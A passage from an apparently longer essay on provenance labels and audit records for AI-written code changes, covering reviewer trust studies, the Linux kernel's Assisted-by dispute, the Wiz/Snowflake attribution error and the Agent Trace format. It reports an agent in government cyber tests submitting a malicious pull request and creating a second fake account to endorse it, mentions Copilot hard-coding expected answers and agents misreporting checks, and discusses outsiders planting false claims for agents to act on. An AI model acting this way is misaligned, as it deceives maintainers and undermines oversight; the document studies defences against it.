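The label was also more useful in the Copilot study than in the experiment by Singh and colleagues, where correctness did not depend on the label and participants lost nothing by ignoring it. Copilot had made some odd mistakes, such as hard-coding the expected answers and giving a lion feathers, so anyone who knew that an AI had written the code had a reason to look for errors that no person would make. Similarly, a label that names an outside account can improve decisions only if claims from outsiders are wrong more often, or if it prompts a check that the reviewer would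 otherwise skip.

Attitudes may have changed as well. A machine-written patch was a novelty to a student in 2020, whereas many developers now review AI-written code every week. Familiarity could weaken the response to the label, but the survey offers little support for this, since respondents who had reviewed more AI-authored pull requests reported only a slightly smaller gap in trust.

The survey covers more than a label. Someone who imagines an AI-authored pull request also imagines a long diff, tests written by the same AI and nobody who can answer questions. Singh and colleagues kept all of that constant and changed only the stated author. Both results could therefore be right if reviewers are wary of what usually comes with AI authorship but pay little attention to the word "AI" beside a single suggestion. Nobody has tested these explanations against each other.

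### Citations that few people check

A label can also affect readers who never look at its contents. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025) report a randomised trial with 303 people recruited online. Each participant asked ChatGPT ten questions of their own and rated their trust in each answer from 1 to 10. Depending on their group, they saw zero, one or five citations after an answer, shown as small bracketed numbers. Hovering over a number revealed a web address.

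The citations were either valid or random. Software found the valid ones by searching the web for pages relevant to the finished answer, and took the random ones from addresses it had found for other people's questions. None of the citations recorded what the model had used.

Ding and colleagues found that participants trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random. Participants trusted answers with five citations no more than answers with one. They trusted answers with random citations less than answers with valid ones, although they could tell the two apart only by hovering over the citations, and they did this for only 193 of the 1,976 answers with citations, or just under 10%. However, about 42% of the people who saw citations checked at least once, and a person who found an irrelevant address behind one answer might well have trusted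 the next few less.

Answers that people checked received lower ratings. Checking may have reduced people's trust, or they may have checked the answers they already doubted. When participants hovered over random citations, the average rating was 7.55, close to the 7.73 for answers with no citations. So the benefit of a random citation disappeared among people who looked at it, although this comparison involves few answers and could miss a modest difference.

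Suppose the agent had written "The check is redundant [1]", with the number linking to the outsider's comment. If reviewers behaved like these participants, most would not open the link, and the number might make the claim more convincing than it would be without a source. A warning that appears only after a click could therefore do harm, so the words "outside account, unchecked" would have to be visible without one.

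Code reviewers may check sources more often than the participants, who were asking about whatever interested them and lost nothing by believing a wrong answer. A maintainer who merges a bad change may have to deal with the consequences. But maintainers review many changes under time pressure, and reading a comment thread takes much more effort than hovering over a number. An experiment with reviewers would need to record how often they open the source as well as how much they trust the claim.

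### Two accounts, one agent

A correctly labeled source can also be misleading. In 2026 the UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, disclosed that agents in its cybersecurity tests had taken unsanctioned actions on the live internet. In the most serious case, an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 created a GitHub account and submitted a malicious pull request to an open-source project. According to the institute's statement, which Willison quotes, the agent then created a second account that posed as another human user and endorsed the change. Out-Law News quotes the institute as calling this an attempt to pressure the maintainer into approving the code, but the attempt failed.

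To the maintainer, this looked like a contributor with a supporter. A label naming the account behind each comment would have been accurate, but it would not have shown that one agent controlled both accounts. We can't tell from one failed attempt how much weight maintainers usually give such endorsements, but people have an obvious reason to take agreement seriously when they believe the second person looked at the code independently.

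The outsider in the filename example could easily do the same thing by replying from a second account, "I checked this too, the library handles it." If the agent then wrote in its description that "two users confirmed that the check is redundant", a maintainer could reasonably feel safer than with one comment, although the evidence would be no better. Repeated claims from a single source swayed the AI readers that Schuster and colleagues tested. To sway people this way, the attacker has to hide that the claims share a source by using a second account.

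Software can detect some of these cases. It could show that both accounts are new, or that neither had taken part in the project before this thread. These facts don't prove that one person or agent runs both accounts, since many honest people reporting their first bug also have new accounts. A patient attacker can also prepare accounts months in advance. A safer label would state that nobody has established that the accounts are independent, and would leave out any count of supporters.

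### A label for the reviewer

No experiment has tested how human reviewers respond to labels on reasons, so the following three-field design is an inference from the evidence above.

| Field | Entry for the filename check | How it could help |
|---|---|---|
| Origin | A comment by an outside account with no rights over this code | The reviewer won't credit the claim to the maintainer who gave the agent its task. |
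| Independence | One source; no independent confirmation known | The reviewer won't count a second account, or the agent's own repetition, as further evidence. |
| Checked | No; nobody has tried an unsafe filename with the library | The reviewer learns which test would settle the question. |

The third field, "checked", is probably the most useful. A reviewer can use the origin to decide how much to doubt a claim, but the "checked" field points to something they can do about it. This fits the survey, in which reviewers said they put more effort into running AI-authored code and less into reading its description. The field may also help a reviewer who has no opinion about outsiders.

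A label that says only "checked" could be harmful for the same reason as an unopened citation. The entry should name the test, the result and whoever ran it, for example "the coding agent tried three unsafe names, and the library rejected all three". A reviewer can then notice that three names are too few, or that the agent that removed the check also chose the tests. Respondents in the survey had similar worries about AI-authored changes, and some described AI-generated tests as superficial. Rahman and colleagues propose that tools separate tests that an AI merely generated from those whose expected results someone has checked independently, but they have not shown that this works.

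The label also has to be where the reviewer is looking. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) recommends putting provenance on the page where people review the change, so that they don't have to guess its origin. It also warns that one label for a whole pull request hides a mixture of origins. That advice concerns who produced the code, but it applies equally to a description that mixes the maintainer's request with the outsider's claim. The outsider's label should be next to the deleted lines, with a link to the full comment.

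Labelling every sentence this way would soon tire people. Tang and colleagues' informed participants reported more effort, even though they had only one fact to keep in mind. A project could show labels only for claims that justify risky changes, such as removing a protection or adding a dependency, and keep the other labels in the record. Someone would have to choose those claims, and if the coding agent did, it could miss an important one.

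An AI-authorship label could stay as a separate item. In the survey, 11.7% of respondents wanted a summary of which parts an AI had generated when the change was human-authored, compared with 35.6% when it was AI-authored. Interest in a statement such as "I can explain and maintain this change" was also higher for AI-authored changes (33.9%, against 16.3%), while interest in naming a maintenance owner hardly differed (12.6%, against 13.8%). Reviewers seem to want somebody to take responsibility for the change, which a name alone doesn't guarantee. For the filename check, it would be most useful to have a person sign the sentence about the library, and a maintainer asked to do that might well test the claim first.

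### The experiment that is missing

The design could be tested fairly cheaply. Reviewers would see the same change and the same reason, attributed at random to a maintainer, an outside account, the library's documentation or nobody. In half the cases the reason would be true and the change safe, and in the other half the reason would be false and the change harmful. The main result would be how well reviewers tell the two apart:

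> discrimination = P(approves | safe change) − P(approves | harmful change)

Suppose that, without labels, reviewers approve 80% of safe changes and 50% of harmful ones, a difference of 30 points. If labels lowered these figures to 60% and 30%, the difference would still be 30 points. Reviewers would be stricter but no better at telling safe changes from harmful ones, and the project would reject more good contributions along with the bad. If the figures instead fell to 78% and 25%, the difference would be 53 points, and reviewers would be better at telling the two apart. The survey can't distinguish these outcomes, because reviewers who refuse more often when in doubt could produce either one.

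The experiment should also let reviewers run the library and should record whether they do, because a good label might work mainly by getting them to test the claim. Otherwise it would measure only how much people believe different sources. One group could see the origin alone, and another could see the origin with the "checked" field. Rahman and colleagues propose a similar comparison for AI-authored code, between a label alone and a label with evidence from the project. They would measure review time and the defects reviewers find.

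## What provenance records let an auditor establish

Suppose the project in the filename example merged the agent's pull request, and two months later somebody uploaded a file whose crafted name the library accepted. The file landed outside the upload folder and overwrote part of the application. An auditor who had to explain how the check disappeared would ask:

1. Who proposed the change, and who approved it?
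2. Which model wrote it?
3. What had the model read?
4. Which claim led it to remove the check?
5. Who checked that claim, and how?
6. What else in the project rests on the same source?

The last question becomes urgent if the outside account turns out to be hostile. Most records projects keep today are about the first two questions, and auditors can't reliably use them to answer even those.

### Commit trailers

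Git stores an author's name, a date and a message with every commit. The message may end in trailers, which are lines in a fixed form such as "Signed-off-by: Ana Ruiz". Programs can search for trailers, and every copy of the repository contains them.

In the Linux kernel, a Signed-off-by line certifies that the contributor has the right to submit the code. The kernel documentation's *AI Coding Assistants* forbids AI agents from adding this line. The human who submits a patch has to review any AI-generated code and take full responsibility for it. An auditor can therefore learn from this line who is responsible for a change, even if a model wrote all of it.

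Kernel developers recorded the use of AI in a second trailer. According to LWN, a news site that covers the kernel closely, Sasha Levin first tried Co-developed-by, and other developers suggested a new tag, Assisted-by. Under the rule that followed, developers were to name the tool and the model version, as in "Assisted-by: Claude:claude-3-opus". An auditor could use that tag to answer the second question, but it contains nothing about the issue thread.

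### The dispute over Assisted-by

On 1 July 2026, Christian Brauner, a kernel maintainer, proposed shortening the tag to "Assisted-by: LLM". He complained that the git history had become free advertising for AI companies, as quoted in a reply by Hildenbrand (2026). Brauner, in *[PATCH RFC] coding-assistants*, argued that reviewers would still know to be careful if the tag were generic. Theodore Ts'o, quoted by Carvalho Chehab (2026), raised a practical objection to model names, pointing out that some developers use unreleased products whose names may not be public.

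Three weeks later, the maintainer of the kernel's documentation circulated a revised version. Corbet (2026), in *[PATCH] coding-assistants* also reported that at least one maintainer was stripping the tags before applying patches, and asked whether the shorter form would stop this. The kernel project adopted it.

Brauner had asked what anyone gained from knowing which model was used. Knowing it helps with audits. If a particular model version turns out to treat planted claims as true unusually often, a project can find and re-examine the changes that version wrote. This works only if nearly everyone records the model's name and nobody removes it.

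Jeff Layton of Red Hat wanted to abolish the tag, partly because nobody had explained why the kernel needed the information. Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the kernel's most senior maintainers, objected in the thread *Documentation: remove the requirement for LLM attribution* (2026). He wanted to know when a contributor had used a model so that he could review the patch accordingly, but he did not care which model. If he suspected a missing tag, he could ask, and a contributor who lied would be to blame.

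Pinchart (2026), in a reply to Brauner, asked for the same information to go instead in the cover letter, the email that introduces a series of patches, or below a line of three dashes in the patch itself. Reviewers see the text in both places, but git doesn't keep it in the project's history. Brauner thought that information useful only during review did not belong in the history. Someone replied in the thread on removal that people can immediately see and search for a standard tag, unlike a vague paragraph. An auditor would agree, because they can search a repository in seconds but would have to find each cover letter in an email archive and interpret it.

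The tag also did not show what the model had done. Konstantin Ryabitsev set up his agent to write "Assisted-by: LLM [design, codegen, tests]". That format would distinguish a model that removed the filename check from one that only wrote tests for the new code, but it would not show why the model removed the check.

Pinchart also pointed to the policy of Kubernetes, a widely used system for running software across many machines. According to LWN's account, which he quotes, Kubernetes requires contributors to disclose AI assistance but forbids them to list an AI as co-author or add trailers such as Assisted-by. This comes close to Pinchart's own preference, because reviewers learn about the AI but the commit history doesn't mention it. But if contributors disclose the assistance in the pull request, the disclosure stays on GitHub, and an auditor working from a copy of the repository will not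 see it.

### What the kernel decided

The kernel's leading maintainers met in Prague on 8 October 2026 and agreed to drop the tag. Linux Stans' *Linux Kernel Quits Making Devs Admit AI Use. Linus Explains* (2026) cites LWN's count that 1,884 of 18,533 changes (about 10%) carried it in the latest development cycle. One maintainer at the meeting guessed that roughly 90% of contributors now use language models. Some had never read the rule, and others kept quiet for fear of a backlash. Corbet told the meeting to enforce the requirement or drop it.

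Levin, who had started with Co-developed-by, wrote the patch that removes the rule. Linuxiac's *Linus Torvalds Rejects AI Coding Bans as Linux Rethinks Disclosure Rules* reports that Kroah-Hartman now supported removal. Pinchart did not want to lose the tag without a replacement. He argued that people learn from a policy what the project expects, even if some of them cheat. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, replied that he expects people to understand what they submit, whatever tools they use. The maintainers still want to know how a contributor made a patch, and suggested that contributors explain this in the cover letter. The kernel's current guidance no longer asks for the tag.

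LPAR's *Corporate Linux* (2026) objects that when serious defects turn up, nobody will easily be able to tell whether a model introduced them. The tag had not solved this problem. Only a tenth of changes were labelled, so a missing label was no evidence that a person had written the code. Still, the kernel project has given up the only record of AI use that came with the code, and the tag might have become useful if it had been better enforced.

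The remaining rules may help an auditor more than the tag did. An AI assistant that finds and fixes a kernel bug must try to reproduce the bug, test the fix, and state what it could not build or test. A similar rule would have required the agent in the filename example to say that nobody had tried an unsafe filename. But the agent would have been reporting on its own work, and agents sometimes misreport what they have checked.

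### A co-author who wrote something else

In August 2026, a commit trailer misled investigators at the security company Wiz about who had written a flaw. Wiz's automated tool had found the flaw, a serious one, in a public repository belonging to Snowflake, a data company (Wiz, 2026). A pull request had replaced a safe way of handling issue titles with an unsafe one, so anybody who opened an issue with a crafted title could run commands on a machine that handled the project's automation. The trailer on the merged commit listed GitHub's Copilot Autofix among the co-authors, and Wiz concluded that an AI had written the flaw.

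That conclusion stood for about eight hours, according to The Next Web's *GitHub disputes Wiz's claim that Copilot Autofix wrote a Snowflake flaw*. Snowflake had squashed the pull request, combining all its commits into one that listed every co-author. The Hacker News, a security news site, read the original commits and found that Copilot's had changed a different file. The unsafe lines were in an August 2025 commit that GitHub attributes to a Snowflake engineer.

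Wiz corrected its post the same evening. The new version describes Copilot as a co-author that had checked the change without noticing the flaw, and says it is unclear whether the change was AI-assisted. Wiz's chief technology officer told ITPro that looking at a pull request's co-authors "is not enough" (*Wiz CTO speaks out amid confusion over Snowflake-GitHub Copilot flaw*).

GitHub says that a human wrote the flawed code and that Copilot Autofix never reviewed it. The Next Web treats this as a direct contradiction of Wiz's account, which only GitHub's logs could resolve. But the two companies may be talking about different tools. Wiz's technology chief attributes the failed check to a GitHub Advanced Security scan, while GitHub's denial concerns Copilot Autofix.

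The original commits showed whose name was on the unsafe lines, but not whether the engineer had used a model, because git does not record that. A project that squashes its pull requests should at least keep the original commits, since the squashed commit doesn't record who changed which file.

### Agent Trace

A newer kind of record connects lines of code to the conversation that produced them. *Agent Trace* (2026) is a draft specification, version 0.1.0, from the company behind the Cursor code editor. An Agent Trace record lists the files in a change. For each file, it lists one or more conversations and the range of lines that each produced. It also gives the contributor as human, AI, mixed or unknown, and can include the model's full name and a link to the conversation.

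In the specification's example, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote lines 42 to 67 of one file, and GPT-4o wrote lines 10 to 25 of another in the same conversation. Someone investigating line 50 of the first file would take three steps:

1. Run git's "blame" command, which finds the last commit that changed the line.
2. Look up the trace record for that commit and file.
3. Find the range that contains line 50 and follow its link to the conversation.

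This is far more precise than a trailer, which covers a whole commit. Cursor also provides sample software that creates the record automatically whenever a file changes, so the record need not depend on a contributor's memory or honesty.

The procedure fails for the filename check because the agent deleted it. The specification counts deletions as contributions, but its line numbers refer to the file after the change, where the deleted lines have no number. "Blame" can't find them either. The auditor could search the history for the commit that removed the check, but would then have to rely on the same conversation having also changed a nearby line. A record of deletions would need the line numbers from the old version.

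Squashing commits can also separate code from its trace record, because in git the record identifies a commit by its hash and the squashed commit has a new one. Unless the project's tools copy the records across, the auditor will find no record at the second step. The specification leaves the handling of rebases and merges to implementers. An optional hash of each range helps software recognise code that has moved, but if the code is gone, there is nothing left to hash.

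Agent Trace is not meant to track legal ownership or the model's training data, assess the quality of contributions, or require a particular interface. The exclusions of training data and quality matter to our auditor. If the model had learned in training that the library rejects unsafe names, the record would not show that. Because quality is out of scope, no standard field shows whether anyone tested the claim.

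The auditor's third and fourth questions therefore depend on the linked conversation. If Cursor or the user has deleted it, the record still shows which model wrote which lines, but not that the agent had read the outsider's comment. If the conversation is private, the auditor needs the cooperation of whoever controls it. The link and the model's name are both optional, and the specification's minimal record shows only that an AI wrote lines 1 to 50 of a file.

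Even a working link does not prove that the conversation is unchanged, because the format has no field for a hash of the conversation. The hash in the example covers the code. It is good enough for following code as it moves between files, but it has only 32 bits, so a forger with an ordinary computer could quickly find a different text with the same hash.

### Gaps in the research

An auditor may still be unable to reconstruct a decision from records in a better format. In their June 2026 survey of the field, Wang and colleagues distinguish two ways of representing an agent's run. Execution provenance is a graph of everything the agent read, produced and did, with links showing what influenced what. Evidence tracing keeps only the links that show whether one text supports, contradicts or contributes content to another.

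Different runs can have the same evidence picture. If the agent read the claim in both the outsider's comment and the library's documentation, the picture can be identical whichever source led to the removal. The auditor therefore needs the execution graph to determine which one did.

Wang and colleagues catalogued benchmarks and datasets in 25 entries and found none that tests the complete chain. If a vendor claims that its tool can trace a merged deletion back to a stranger's comment, no benchmark in that catalogue can verify the claim. Wang and colleagues also found little reporting of tamper-evident traces, which reveal any later alteration, or of attested traces, which come with proof of how they were produced.

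These findings apply to the 71 works in the survey, which Wang and colleagues collected by following citations from 15 starting points. No second person independently checked their coding, and they warn that work missing from their tables may still exist. The 17 unrefereed preprints are concentrated in areas where the survey finds its sharpest gaps, such as observability, so its conclusions there are less secure.

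### A record that would answer the questions

The failures above suggest a minimal record with five parts:

- **The change.** The lines added and removed, the commits before and after any squash, and the accounts that proposed, approved and merged the change, taken from the site's login records.
- **The run.** The model and its version, and every tool call in order.
- **The inputs.** An identifier for each text the model read, with its author, the time the agent fetched it and a cryptographic hash. The text itself goes in a separate store.
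- **The reasons.** Each claim offered for the change, linked to the texts it may have come from, with a note of how somebody established the link: the model's own citation, a match between texts, or a rerun without the source.
- **The checks.** Each test of a claim, its result and who ran it, or an explicit statement that nobody tested it.

Software can fill in everything except the reasons, which the model or an analyst has to supply. The table compares this record with existing ones, assuming contributors have filled in the optional fields.

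| Auditor's question | Commit with trailers | Agent Trace record alone | Agent Trace with the conversation | Minimal record |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who proposed and approved the change? | Names, which may be false or misleading after a squash | Human or AI, but no names | The user's request, but not the approval | Yes |
| Which model wrote it? | Only if the tag names it | Yes, for lines that still exist | Yes | Yes |
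| What had it read? | No | No | Whatever the saved conversation includes | Yes |
| Which claim led to the removal? | Only if the message names it | No | Likely candidates | Candidates, with the evidence for each |
| Who checked the claim? | At most, who reviewed the patch | No | Any tests in the conversation | Yes |
| What else rests on the same source? | Only changes that cite it | No | Only by searching every conversation | Every run that read it |

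Even the full record only partly answers the fourth question, but it gives an auditor the material for context attribution, a tracker such as NeuroTaint, or a rerun.

To answer the last question, the auditor would search the inputs for the outside account. If its posts appeared in the inputs of 200 runs, they probably had no effect on most of them, but after a breach, a list that is too long is safer than one that omits a dangerous change. The auditor could start with runs that removed a protection or whose stated reasons link to the account.

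### What the record costs

Storage is manageable if the software saves each text once. Because an agent's prompt grows with every tool call, a log of complete prompts repeats the early text hundreds of times. If each of n calls adds s tokens, then:

> complete prompts: s × n(n + 1) / 2
>
> each text saved once: s × n

In a run of 300 calls that each add 1,000 tokens, logging the full prompt for every call stores about 45 million tokens, while logging each text only once stores 300,000. At roughly four bytes per token, that is 180 megabytes versus 1.2 megabytes per run, or 1.8 terabytes versus 12 gigabytes for 10,000 runs. The shorter log still has to list which texts were in each prompt and include any summary that replaced part of the conversation.

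A conversation may contain private material, such as customers' names or a programmer's unguarded remarks about colleagues, and people may be entitled to have it deleted. If the project stores the texts separately from the log, it can delete a text and keep its hash. But anyone with the hash can recover a short text, such as a phone number, by hashing every possibility until one matches. The software should therefore add a long random value to each text before hashing it, and delete that value together with the text. After the deletion, an auditor can still establish that the model read something at that point, but not what it was.

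Secrets need protection before anything is stored. An agent that lists a server's settings may print passwords, and an archive of such output would attract thieves. Filters can replace passwords with a marker, but they are imperfect, and an attacker could disguise a planted claim as a key so that the filter removes it from the evidence. A project could keep an encrypted original that only two people together can open. The same restricted store could hold the names of unreleased models, which would address Ts'o's objection without losing the information.

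An auditor also has to be able to trust the log's keeper. A chain of hashes exposes an alteration only if the keeper can't rebuild the entire chain, so the project should regularly send the latest hash to an outside party. In the Snowflake dispute, a hash lodged with an outside party at the time would have let GitHub show that nobody had changed its logs since, but Wiz would still have depended on GitHub to release them.
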